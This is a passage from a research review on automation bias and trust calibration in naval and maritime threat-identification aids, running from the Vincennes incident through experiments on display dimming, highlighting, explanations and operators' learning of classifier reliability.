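The crew trusted a colleague's spoken altitude reports over correct system data, which is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been his only source of information. Fogarty's superiors, Crist and Crowe, disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship from a military airfield and did not answer warnings. He added that without the F-14 label the aircraft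 would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator had assigned it that kind of threat level soon after take-off, before the crew had much evidence about it.

*Time* magazine's headline on the inquiry's leaked findings, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, is too simple if Cox (2018) is right about the track numbers. In *The Fog of War*, Cox, a Navy historian, explains that the airliner was first track 4474 on the *Vincennes*. The computer then adopted 4131, the number used by the nearby frigate *Sides*, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, his staff correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The inquiry's timeline does show an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, when that track was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. But Fogarty did not use this to explain the reports of a descent, and he ruled out a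 crossover of tracks on the data link.

In Cox's account, the crew had accurate data about the wrong aircraft, partly because the software reused a number that people were still using. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that choices made during software development contributed to four military failures, including that of the *Vincennes*. The transponder readout also supports that argument, because it did not automatically follow the selected track. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make it do so.

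The clearest overtrust in Aegis was among officers who were not aboard the *Vincennes*. Commander David Carlson of the *Sides* correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but Cox reports that he did not pass this on because he assumed the *Vincennes* crew had better information. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who approved the engagement from another ship, relied partly on his confidence in Aegis and had no live data link to check what he was told. Both men trusted the sensors, but they received the crew's interpretation of the sensor data.

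The inquiry also criticised the displays. The large screen that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time, so they had to look down at a small readout or ask someone. Crowe wanted the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. A year earlier, the crew of another US ship, the *Stark*, had made the opposite error by failing to recognise an attack. The two incidents led the Navy to fund research on decision support, including the programme that Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*. Morrison later helped test a display that moves less important aircraft into the background.

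### The dimming experiment

In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005), St. John, Smallman and colleagues tested 27 experienced US Navy users in a realistic air defence simulation. The users watched a crowded airspace and carried out defensive responses against aircraft that posed a significant threat. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The researchers compared this display with a baseline that dimmed nothing.

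An aircraft may become more threatening when it leaves an air lane, turns towards the ship, speeds up or switches on its fire-control radar. An operator has to notice such changes among many irrelevant symbols. "Heuristic" in the paper's title means that the automation works by rules of thumb, which will sometimes be wrong. Some of the same researchers started another design from this premise. In *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, St. John, Manes and Osga expect automation of complex thinking to be incomplete, simplistic or otherwise not fully reliable.

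With dimming, responses to threatening aircraft were 25% timelier than on the baseline display. The benefit was greatest for threats in more peripheral locations, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display. The users still distrusted the algorithm's ratings and spot-checked aircraft, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats.

Officers were faster with the aid even though they distrusted it, probably because dimming shortened the search and left the judgement to them. If 10 out of 60 symbols stay bright, an officer can look at those 10 first and then decide from their course, speed and altitude which ones matter. A measure of reliance that counted only agreement with the system's verdict would miss officers' use of the algorithm to decide where to look first.

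The small effect on threat judgements is encouraging, since officers who deferred to the algorithm would have started dismissing the aircraft it dimmed. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the algorithm was wrong. If it nearly always agreed with experienced officers, their judgements would have stayed the same whether they checked its ratings or followed them blindly. The spot-checking makes blind acceptance less likely, but the decisive test is whether officers catch real threats that the algorithm dims by mistake.

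The 25% average could also hide those cases. Suppose officers take an average of 40 seconds to respond without dimming and 30 seconds with it. If the algorithm wrongly dims one threat in ten and officers take 80 seconds to respond to it, the average is still 30 seconds as long as they respond to the other nine in about 24. The display would appear to work well even though it doubled the response time for the threats where officers most needed to correct the algorithm. An agency testing a similar display should report response times for wrongly dimmed threats separately.

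How often such mistakes happen depends partly on where the designer sets the threshold. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* compared two dimmed displays, one with a medium threshold and one with a high threshold, against a standard display. Feher also co-wrote the 2005 paper, and the assessment probably accompanied the same experiment. A high threshold makes the search easier by leaving fewer bright symbols, but it dims more of the doubtful aircraft. With 200 tracks, a high threshold might leave 10 bright, while a medium one might leave 50. An officer with 10 bright symbols has more time to spot-check dim ones and more reason to do so.

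### Dimming, hiding and labelling

Hiding low-threat aircraft clears the screen more than dimming them does, but it also removes the evidence an operator would need to notice a mistake. If a wrongly rated aircraft is only dimmed, its position and course stay visible, and an officer who sees it turn towards the ship can check it without first switching off a filter.

Labelling an aircraft "non-threat" creates a different problem, because the operator can accept the label without looking at the data. The "F-14" tag on the *Vincennes* shows how quickly people can stop questioning an identification once it is on the screen. While the tag was displayed, one officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and the crew went on treating the aircraft as an F-14. A dimmed symbol suggests only that other aircraft deserve attention first. Dimming also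 doesn't direct the operator to a single suspect, unlike an aid that highlights one.

This is a reason to expect less overreliance from dimming, but the experiment compared dimming only with an ordinary display, not with hidden or labelled tracks. Operators can also learn to read a dim symbol as "safe". After months in which every dimmed track has proved harmless, they may stop checking dimmed tracks and make the same error of omission as with a hidden track.

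Dimming alone would not have solved the problem on the *Vincennes*. An algorithm might have dimmed Flight 655 if it gave most weight to the steady climb, the airway and the civilian code, but it would have left the flight bright if it gave most weight to the direct approach and the unanswered warnings. If the algorithm had also used the crew's identification as an input, the mistaken "F-14" entry would have raised the threat rating, and the crew could have taken the bright symbol as independent evidence that they were right. Maritime systems that let operators edit a vessel's identity carry the same risk, so they should show which inputs to a rating came from a person.

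### From aircraft to ships

With only two levels of brightness, dimming sorts tracks into "look first" and "look later". With several levels, or brightness that rises smoothly with the score, it becomes a risk gradient. A gradient shows more of the differences between scores and avoids a sudden jump at the cut-off. But people find it hard to tell a middle shade from its neighbours, especially when the symbols are far apart or the room lighting changes. Brightness also can't show how uncertain the score is, so some designers have tried to show this in the symbol itself.

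That omission matters more at sea, where a small boat without AIS may score low only because the system lacks data on it. Dimming would then make the boat harder to see. Designers could keep a track at full brightness until the system has enough data to justify dimming it, but a busy coast may have so many small boats that the display would dim few tracks.

The gain in speed may also be worth less for ships. The Airbus was approaching the *Vincennes* at five to six miles a minute, while a ship at ten knots takes six minutes to cover one nautical mile. Finding a ship a few seconds sooner will rarely change the outcome. The benefit for peripheral threats could matter more, because an operator with several hundred vessels on the screen may not look at some parts of it for a long time. It would take a longer test with real vessel traffic to find out whether dimming would bring a slow-moving suspect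 to the operator's attention an hour earlier.

The participants were also experienced naval users who knew how threatening aircraft behave, so they could question the algorithm when a rating looked wrong. A new watchkeeper at a port authority may not know why a tanker has slowed down, and spot-checking a dimmed track does little good if they can't interpret it. The naval users probably also met threats more often than operators do on a real watch, and so had more reason to keep checking.

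The evidence comes from one simulation. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Manes and colleagues, 2004) is an earlier conference paper with the same title, task and number of participants as the later paper, so it should not count as a replication. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, by some of the same team (St. John, Smallman and Manes), tested instant replay and other aids for noticing changes after an interruption, with 35 participants in a naval air warfare simulation. It did not test dimming, but interruptions are a problem for dimmed displays too. If a vessel's symbol brightens while the operator is on the telephone, they return to one more bright symbol and may not realise that it has just changed. A mark that stays on the track until someone opens it would keep the change visible.

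## An aid that highlights the ship most likely to be hostile

Dimming leaves the operator several bright symbols to choose from, while highlighting a single ship points to one. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton and colleagues tested a highlighting aid in a simulation where one of six ships was always hostile. People did better with the highlight than without it, but they found the hostile ship less often than they would have by always following it. When the aid highlighted the wrong ship, they usually chose that ship.

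### Finding one hostile ship among six

The team recruited 128 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and dropped two who did not seem to be paying attention. The participants had no naval experience. Each saw a yellow cross for their own ship and six numbered green circles for the other ships. When they clicked an arrow, their ship moved one step and the other six moved at the same time.

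One of the six ships was hostile and reacted to the participant by either hunting or shadowing. A hunting ship took whichever step brought it closest to the cross. A shadowing ship copied the participant's step to keep its distance. The other five ships ignored the participant. Three headed for invisible fixed points and two patrolled in rectangles. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, to imitate tides, wind and ordinary manoeuvres. After 5 to 35 moves, the participant named the hostile ship and its behaviour. Six ships and two behaviours give 12 possible answers, so a random guess had about an 8% chance of being right.

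The task is hard because, to recognise a shadowing ship, people have to remember their own last few moves and compare them with those of six other ships. Unaided participants in earlier versions were right about 50% of the time. In *Detection of Hostile Intent by Spatial Movements*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) found that people identified the hostile ship only about 60% of the time even when no moves were random. People did better if they varied their direction but sometimes held it for several moves, probably because holding a direction shows which ships are keeping up, and turning then shows which of those only happened to be going the same way.

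The algorithm behind the highlight did not have this memory problem. For each ship, it counted the moves that matched a hunter's behavior and the moves that matched a shadower's. It updated these counts after every move and, from the sixth move on, turned the ship with the highest count of either kind yellow. Suppose that after 12 moves ship 2 has matched a shadower 8 times and ship 5 has matched a hunter 7 times. Ship 2 is highlighted. If ship 5 matches a hunter on the next two moves and ship 2 matches a shadower on neither, ship 5 leads 9 to 8 and the highlight switches to it.

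The highlight became more reliable with more moves, as the instructions explained. In simulations, its accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves. Its errors also depended on how the participant steered. If a patrolling ship was heading left and the participant kept pressing left, the ship appeared to be shadowing the participant's. This coincidence could mislead both the aid and the participant, and a change of course would have exposed it to both.

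Each participant completed 8 trials without the aid, 16 with it, and then 2 more without it. During the aided trials, half the participants also saw a written reason for the highlight, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

### Too little use and too much

With the highlight, participants gave the right answer in 75% of trials and made about 16 moves before deciding, compared with 20 moves without it. The highlight was on the hostile ship in 87% of trials.

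The 12-point gap is larger than the loss from not always following the aid, because a right answer also had to include the ship's behaviour, which the highlight did not show. When people chose the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so they must have chosen the right ship in about 81% of trials (0.75 / 0.93). Always choosing the highlighted ship would have found the right one in 87% of trials, so the loss was about 6 points.

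Participants chose the highlighted ship in 87% of trials, the same figure as the aid's accuracy. That looks like perfect trust calibration, but they did not accept and reject the highlight in the right trials. When the highlight was on the wrong ship, they still chose that ship 71% of the time. Patton and colleagues do not give the rate for correct highlights, but it follows from the other figures:

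0.87 = 0.87 × (rate when right) + 0.13 × 0.71, so the rate when right ≈ 0.89

In 100 typical trials, the choices would be roughly as follows.

| | Highlight right (87 trials) | Highlight wrong (13 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the highlighted ship | 78 | 9 (misuse) |
| Participant chose another ship | 9 (disuse) | 4 |

The two kinds of error were equally common, so they cancel out in the overall rate, but rejecting a correct highlight (disuse) did more harm than following a wrong one (misuse). Anyone who rejected a correct highlight was certain to miss the hostile ship. Following a wrong highlight lost a right answer only if the participant would otherwise have found the ship, and unaided people did so about half the time. The nine cases of disuse therefore lost nine right answers, and the nine cases of misuse perhaps four or five. A warning to distrust the aid could easily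 have lowered these participants' scores.

It is less clear how much of the 71% is automation bias. Patton and colleagues note that it is significantly below 87% and conclude that people were not agreeing blindly. But it is also far above what independent mistakes would produce. Someone who missed the hostile ship every time, and chose evenly among the other five, would match a wrong highlight in only 20% of cases. Some of the agreement may have arisen because the same misleading movements fooled both the person and the algorithm. Researchers could check this by running the algorithm on the eight opening trials and counting how often unaided participants chose the ship it would have wrongly highlighted. Patton and colleagues do not report this comparison. Each participant also saw only about two wrong highlights, so the 71% is based on far fewer decisions than the other figures.

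Although stopping sooner saved time, people who made more moves were right more often, with or without the aid. By stopping after 16 moves, participants also gave the algorithm less data while its accuracy was still rising. The aid isn't the only reason people stop early. In a 2024 follow-up with three, six or nine vessels, *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, participants generally gathered far less evidence than was optimal. In an operations room, a flag based on ten minutes of track should therefore look different from one based on six hours.

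When the aid disappeared for the last two trials, accuracy fell below its level in the opening trials. The team had expected it to rise, because they thought the highlight would free people to watch one ship closely and learn what hostile behaviour looked like, but participants apparently had no attention to spare for learning. They also made only about 17 moves in these trials, compared with the unaided average of 20, so some of the decline may reflect a new habit of deciding early. Two trials per person are too few to separate that from a loss of skill.

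### Why the stated reason made little difference

Participants who saw a reason for the highlight trusted the aid more, rating it 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 among those who saw only the highlight. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or number of moves. Those who saw a reason followed wrong highlights in 74% of cases and those who did not in 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and behaviour and found that, on average, people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

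The participants did notice the text, pausing for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. Patton and colleagues suggest that it helped little because it described the ship's behaviour, which people could already recognise once they were looking at the right ship. Reading it also competed with keeping track of the moves, and it sat below the map, away from the ships.

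Another problem with this kind of reason is that it came from the same count as the highlight. If a patrolling ship happened to move in step with the participant, the count was accurate but the conclusion was wrong, and the text made that conclusion look better supported. The text also left out the other suspects' counts, and nine matching moves out of 15 mean little if another ship has eight. Giving the counts for the two ships with the most matching moves would at least show when the choice was close.

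### Showing past positions instead of a suspect

A year earlier, the team had tried helping people's memory without naming a suspect. In *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2022) drew a line through each ship's last nine positions. The 33 participants whose data they kept were right in 66% of trials with these trails and 57% without them. They made almost the same number of moves in both cases (15.5 and 15.8), so the trails helped them get more out of the same evidence. A second experiment with 33 people also found a benefit, which was similar with three ships and with six.

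The gain from the trail was smaller than the gain from the highlight, though the experiments used different participants. But a trail doesn't mark any ship as likely to be hostile, so it cannot lead operators to follow a wrong judgment the way a highlight can. A trail is only as accurate as the positions in it, so a ship broadcasting a false AIS track would leave a believable trail.

Trails also removed only some of the difficulty. Accuracy fell from 58% with three ships to 47% with six, and real screens can show hundreds. A distant hunter was especially hard to spot because it needs only slight changes of heading to close in. The researchers recommend trails for smaller groups of suspicious ships and suggest dimming ships that an algorithm has judged harmless. A display could likewise highlight the suspect ship and show its trail so the operator can check it, but neither experiment tested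 the two together.

All these experiments differ from a real watch in ways that matter for overtrust. Every trial contained a hostile ship, and participants in the highlighting experiment knew it, so the aid never had to leave all six ships unmarked. On most nights at sea no ship is hostile, and the experiment did not test what operators do when the aid highlights an innocent ship among other innocent ships. Participants could also test a suspect by steering their own ship. A coast guard operator ashore has to use a radio call or a patrol boat, which takes longer and may alert the suspect. Participants also had to recognise only two patterns of hostile behaviour, learned in a few minutes of practice, while real hostile behaviour is more varied.

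### Reasons when the operator has evidence of their own

Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, used a task closer to maritime surveillance. The participants were 27 staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, civilians with little or no experience of identifying vessels. They classified vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect, using a radar display, AIS details and a recommendation from software that analysed data from a drone. They also had a list of suspicious behaviours and a decision tree.

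Each participant used three versions of the display. The simplest showed the recommendation with a coloured indicator for each of three kinds of evidence: the vessel's appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic emissions. Green meant no threat, red a possible threat and yellow no information. The second version added written reasons, and the third also added projections. Participants identified 20 vessels with each version, and the recommendation was wrong for six of them. Chan reports the results below, except for the overall accuracy, which is calculated from the first two rows.

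| | Indicators only | With reasons | With reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Wrong advice rejected and vessel correctly identified | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Average time to reject wrong advice correctly | 26 s | 33 s | 33 s |

The written information reduced disuse but did not measurably reduce misuse. Accuracy rose because people accepted more correct recommendations. The changes in the second row were not statistically significant, but each version had only six wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a real effect in either direction. Chan notes that some earlier studies, including work on managing uninhabited vehicles, found improvement with both correct and incorrect advice.

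A summary statistic can hide this pattern. Chan calculated d′, which measures how well people distinguish correct from wrong advice:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. The average d′ rose from 1.99 with indicators only to 2.66 with all the information, but almost all the improvement came from the first term, which reflects how often participants accepted correct recommendations. The fuller display didn't protect them from the software's errors, since they accepted 14% of the wrong recommendations with the simplest display and 15% with the fullest. An agency that mainly fears following a false flag should ask for the acceptance rates for correct and wrong recommendations separately.

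With every display, the participants did much better than the software, which was right about only 70% of vessels, whereas people in the hostile-ship experiment did worse than the aid. This difference is probably because Chan's participants had information the software lacked. The software's recommendations were wrong when the ship's own radar or AIS indicated a different answer, and the participants could see both. Patton and colleagues' participants saw the same movements as the algorithm and remembered them less well, so they had little to add. An operator with a camera, a radio and local knowledge is more like Chan's participants, if there is time to use them.

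This also helps explain why the reasons did not expose the software's mistakes. The reasons described the drone's evidence, and the mistakes came from what the drone had not seen. Suppose the text correctly describes a vessel as looking like a trawler and moving at trawling speed, but the vessel's AIS details list a different type. An operator may need a stronger argument to overrule that explanation than to overrule a label with no explanation. The extra seven seconds people took to reject wrong advice fit that interpretation. A short line such as "AIS and ship's radar not used" would direct the operator to the missing evidence, although Chan did not test one.

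### Charts or a conversation

Explanations can also increase misuse, especially when they are easy to read. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check alerts about cyberattacks on drone networks. One group saw only the software's verdict. Another could explore dashboard charts showing which data had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could question a language model with access to the same analyses. All three groups checked the same 20 alerts, of which 6 were wrong, as in Chan's experiment. The researchers varied the software's stated confidence so that a high figure did not reliably mean a correct alert.

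Participants recorded a decision before and after using their interface, so Nguyen and colleagues could see when people abandoned a correct judgement after the software disagreed. In those cases, people who saw only the verdict kept their correct judgement 57% of the time, compared with 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the conversation. Final accuracy was 62% with the verdict only, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the conversation.

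Both kinds of explanation therefore raised the total score but made people more likely to abandon a correct judgement. Someone who accepted every alert would have scored 70%. The people who asked the language model questions did barely better than that, even though they rated its explanations slightly more useful (4.10) than the dashboard group rated theirs (3.90). Trust was almost identical, at 4.23 for the language model and 4.20 for the dashboard.

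The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, and each group had only about 19 people, so the difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the difference between having explanations and having none. The participants were reviewing incidents afterwards, and none of the alerts concerned ships. Still, a maritime system that answers questions about a flagged vessel in fluent prose could have the same effect, because the operator gets a coherent account without having to look at the track.

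Nguyen and colleagues propose, but did not test, making quick agreement harder when the software's confidence is low, for example by requiring the operator to match the software's claim to a trend in a chart before confirming. At sea, the operator could be required to find the AIS gap that the explanation mentions. That would catch an invented gap, but it would not help where the evidence is real and the conclusion is wrong, as with the patrolling ship that happened to move in step with the participant. There, the system would have to make the operator check evidence it had not already used, such as a camera image or the master's answer on the radio.

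## Learning how reliable a vessel classifier is

Operators who use the same classifier for months form an opinion of how often it is right, and that opinion affects which of its outputs they check. Three experiments at the University of Western Australia show how people form this opinion when they find out after every vessel whether the classifier was right. Operators on a real watch seldom find out, so an estimate formed the same way can be badly wrong.

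### An aid that gets better and worse without warning

The participants were 260 undergraduates taking part for course credit. Each saw a chart of sea depths with vessels shown as small white circles. The software highlighted one vessel at a time. The student used a set of rules to put it into one of six classes, such as cargo vessel, and rated how likely that answer was to be right. The aid then recommended a class, which the student could accept or reject. The next screen showed the correct class, the student's answer and the aid's answer. There the student used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

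The researchers changed the aid's reliability partway through for seven of the eight groups without announcing the changes. Students in the third experiment heard at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, and the others heard nothing about its reliability. The table shows the share of correct advice in each stretch of 40 vessels.

| Experiment and group | Vessels 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
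|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1, low | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 2, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2, start high | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 2, start low | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 3, large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind and never quite reached it. The latest outcome also had a large effect, so estimates fell after one wrong recommendation and rose after one correct one. Reacting this way was a mistake in this task. In the third experiment, for example, when the aid was 90% reliable, it made exactly one error in every block of ten vessels, so after that error it was certain to be right for the rest of the block.

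*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which covers the second and third experiments, reports that students who had experienced low reliability gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability later, when it was highly reliable again. A classifier that performs badly for a month because of a faulty receiver may therefore stay underused after the repair.

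The students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought it was more reliable than their own classification. If two operators both think a classifier is right 75% of the time, the one who expects to be right 60% of the time would tend to follow it, while the one who expects to be right 85% of the time would tend to overrule it. Low reliability also made the students' estimates of the aid's reliability diverge from how often they accepted its advice. After a system has been unreliable for a while, a supervisor who asks watch staff how reliable they think it is will therefore learn less about whether they follow it. The experiments measured the students' estimates of reliability, which are one part of trust, but not how they felt about relying on the aid when something was at stake.

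### How one more case changes the estimate

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, went back to the same data to find out how each student's estimate changed from one vessel to the next. They dropped 20 students who seemed not to be engaging with the slider and fitted eight models to the answers of each of the other 240:

- **Equal weight.** The person assumes the aid has one fixed level of reliability and counts all past cases equally. This is a Bayesian model.
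- **Delta rule.** After each case, the person moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest outcome.
- **Two-speed delta rule.** The person keeps a slow and a fast estimate, and uses the slow one unless the two are far apart.
- **Memory sampling (three models).** The person recalls particular cases. In one version this is a single past case, usually a recent one. In another it is either the last case or the average of them all. In the third, the person thinks back to earlier times when the aid had the same recent run of right and wrong answers, and expects what came next then.
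- **Step change.** The person keeps the same estimate until there is strong evidence against it, then works out a new one from the cases since the apparent change.
- **No learning.** The estimate stays where it started.

The delta rule is a single line:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves toward the outcome after each case. An error lowers an estimate of 80% to 77.6% if α = 0.03, and to 52% if α = 0.35. Older cases still count, but each new one reduces their weight.

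The example below applies the two-speed version to an invented sequence of outcomes. It uses the average values that Strickland and colleagues obtained for the "start high" group: a starting estimate of 74%, learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a threshold of 30 percentage points.

| After | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | More than 30 points apart? | Estimate the person gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
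| Start | 74% | 74% | No | 74% |
| Ten correct in a row | 81% | Almost 100% | No | 81% |
| One error | 78% | 65% | No | 78% |
| A second error | 76% | 42% | Yes | 42% |
| One correct | 77% | 62% | No | 77% |

The first error barely changes the estimate, the second nearly halves it, and one correct recommendation brings it most of the way back. An operator who followed this pattern might check everything for an hour after two bad flags and then go back to accepting advice, although two errors in 13 cases are quite normal for an aid that is right 85% of the time. Someone with a lower threshold would react to the first error.

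The two-speed model described the students best in seven of the eight groups, on a measure of fit that penalises complexity. In the eighth group a memory model did better, but only because of one student with an unusual pattern of answers. The simple delta rule also did well, but no single learning rate could match both the students' sharp reaction to the last case and their slow drift over many cases.

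The equal-weight model did badly, and the difference between the models matters for safety. Suppose a classifier has been right in 180 of 200 cases, then someone starts feeding it false AIS data and it gets the next ten wrong. An operator who weighs all cases equally would still estimate its accuracy at 86% (180 out of 210). The slow delta rule would give 66% and the fast one about 1%. Strickland and colleagues point out that a strong reaction to recent errors is useful when reliability really has changed.

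Not everyone learned in the same way. One model clearly fit best for 83% of the students. Among these, the no-learning model fit best for 7% to 47%, depending on the group. The highest figure came from the group whose aid dropped from 90% to 70% reliability and then recovered. Some of these students may not have been trying. But if people can respond so little to a 20-point drop over 40 vessels when they see every answer, a watch team relying on memory alone is unlikely to notice a similar decline in bad weather.

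Telling students the aid's record raised their starting estimates of its reliability. The fitted starting estimates were 77% to 84% in the third experiment, where students were told 90%, and 67% to 74% in the second, where they were told nothing. These figures may be low because the software reset the slider to 50 before every answer.

An operations room also differs from this experiment in other ways. The students had only one task, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy people may stop updating their estimate of the aid's reliability and rely on an old one. They also expect experienced operators to behave more like the step-change model, revising their opinion only after a notable event. The aid's errors were unrelated to the vessel's features, whereas a real classifier may be excellent with container ships and poor with small wooden boats. A single estimate of its reliability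 would then be inaccurate for both.

### When most answers never arrive

The students got 120 or 160 answers in one experiment, but a coast guard station might confirm two classifications a week. Suppose its classifier falls from 95% to 55% reliable and the operator, whose estimate was correct before, learns at the slow rate. After 20 confirmed cases, which would take ten weeks, the operator's estimate would average about 77%, still 22 points too high. After 40 cases, it would average about 67%.

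The confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because they depend on what the operator chose to investigate. In the earlier example of 2,000 vessels, 18 of the 117 flags are right. Suppose the operator follows up only the 40 flags that look most worrying, and these include 15 of the 18 real threats. The operator then finds that 15 of 40 flags were right, or 38%, compared with 15% for all flags. If the operator assumes instead that the 77 dismissed flags were false alarms, the figure becomes 15 out of 117, or 13%. Either way, nobody finds out about the three threats among the dismissed flags. A patrol can also record a false alarm when the threat was real, for instance if it arrives after a smuggler has thrown the cargo overboard.

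An operator who trusts flags too little can stay that way, because an operator who stops investigating flags no longer learns which ones were right. Suppose half of a system's flags are right, and an operator investigates only while expecting at least 30% of them to be. The operator starts at 50% and learns at the fast rate. One false flag lowers the estimate to 32.5% and a second lowers it to 21%, so the operator stops investigating and the estimate stays at 21%. The chance that the first two flags are both false is one in four. An operator who started at 90% would have kept investigating after the same two flags and learned that the estimate was too high.

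Unflagged vessels bias the operator's estimate in the opposite direction, towards overtrust. If one passes and nothing seems to happen, the operator may count that as a correct result. An operator who starts at 90% and learns at the slow rate reaches 99.5% after 100 such vessels. The estimate rises by the same amount if one of the 100 was carrying drugs, because nobody stopped it.

Checking a random sample would reduce the bias, and the dismissed flags are the best place to start. In the example, investigating a random 20 of the 77 dismissed flags would have a 60% chance of finding at least one of the three missed threats, compared with about 2% for finding either of the two threats among the 1,883 unflagged vessels with a sample of the same size. For unflagged traffic, it would be more practical for a station to replay recordings of known cases during quiet periods, remove the flag from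 some of them, and tell operators afterwards what they missed. The station could also display the results of all its checks together, because one operator may see only a few outcomes a year.

### Looking for mines without being told the answer

Mine detection gives some idea of what people do when no answers come back. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. They got feedback during training but not in the test blocks. In two of those blocks an aid drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. It was right about 83% of the images in both, but it made different errors:

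| In 100 images, 50 with a mine | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 39 | 45 |
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Share of rectangles that are right | 87% | 79% |

Doubling the false alarms did not significantly change the participants' trust in the aid, which they rated on a questionnaire after each block. This may be because the total number of errors stayed the same. It may also be because novices without feedback have trouble recognising a false alarm, since a rectangle around a rock looks to them much like a rectangle around a mine. Trained sonar operators would probably notice more of the errors.

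Their decisions did change. Participants who did not know the setting were more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, although half the images contained mines at every setting. Knocton and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation. The aid marked 57 images at the high setting and 45 at the low one, so anyone who relied on it would have reported more mines even if they felt the same about it.

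Before each block with the aid, the researchers told half the participants how it was set. These participants' readiness to report a mine stayed about the same at both settings, and they trusted the aid more than the other participants did. They did not find mines significantly better, so their higher trust is not proof of better calibration. The researchers also described the aid inaccurately. They told participants to expect false alarms in 24% or 12% of the trials, but those rates applied only to images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. The description made the aid sound twice as prone to false alarms as it was, yet participants who heard it trusted the aid more than those who did not, which suggests that they were responding partly to the fact of being told. An agency that publishes its software's error rates should expect staff to trust the software more,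 and should check separately whether they have understood the numbers.

The aid did not help participants once they had practised. Without it, they were right 70% of the time in their first block and 84% in their second. With it, they were right 81% of the time at its low setting and 82% at its high setting. At the high setting, they were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects than in the second block without the aid. The comparison is harder to interpret because participants were still learning the task. Even so, an aid that is right about as often as its user will add little unless the two make different mistakes and the user can tell which is more likely to be right in a given case.

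### Warning people that their trust is off

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another University of Western Australia experiment, tested whether telling people when their trust in automated advice is inappropriate helps them use it more accurately. Participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles and agreed or disagreed with the advice, sometimes with more information about it and sometimes with less. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, one group received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The experiment found that the additional information made people's use of the advice more accurate, and that they also decided faster and reported a lower workload. The messages did not improve accuracy.

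The message probably failed because it gave people nothing new to judge the advice with. Someone told to check more carefully still has to know which part of the display might contradict the advice. A maritime version could be more specific, such as "You accepted the last five classifications without opening the radar track, and two were wrong."

Such a message also requires data showing that two classifications were wrong. Researchers have the correct answers in an experiment. In service, the software could count how often an operator opens the track history, but without confirmed outcomes that count would not distinguish overtrust from justified trust. An operator who accepts 95% of classifications is relying on the system too much if it is right 70% of the time, but hardly so if it is right 95% of the time and the operator rejects the incorrect classifications.

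Training might help where on-screen messages do not. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a plan to test this in a ship's bridge simulator. Maritime officers and technically trained people from outside shipping will first navigate by hand, then supervise an automated passage that includes one deliberately flawed decision. Some of them will receive training in trust calibration. The comparison should help show whether seagoing experience makes the flaw easier to spot. But a test with only one fault cannot show how trust recovers over the following weeks, and the Australian students' low estimates after a bad spell suggest that this recovery needs testing too.

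## Confidence labels on automated advice

An operator who knows that a classifier is right 75% of the time still has to work out which quarter of its answers to reject. A confidence label on each vessel's flag should help, but experiments with such labels have had mixed results. Pilots handled icing better when they had confidence information, but students choosing between vehicles and volunteers sorting coloured dots did not do better with it. Much of the difference in results probably comes from how often the low-confidence advice was right.

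### "Somewhat" and "highly" confident

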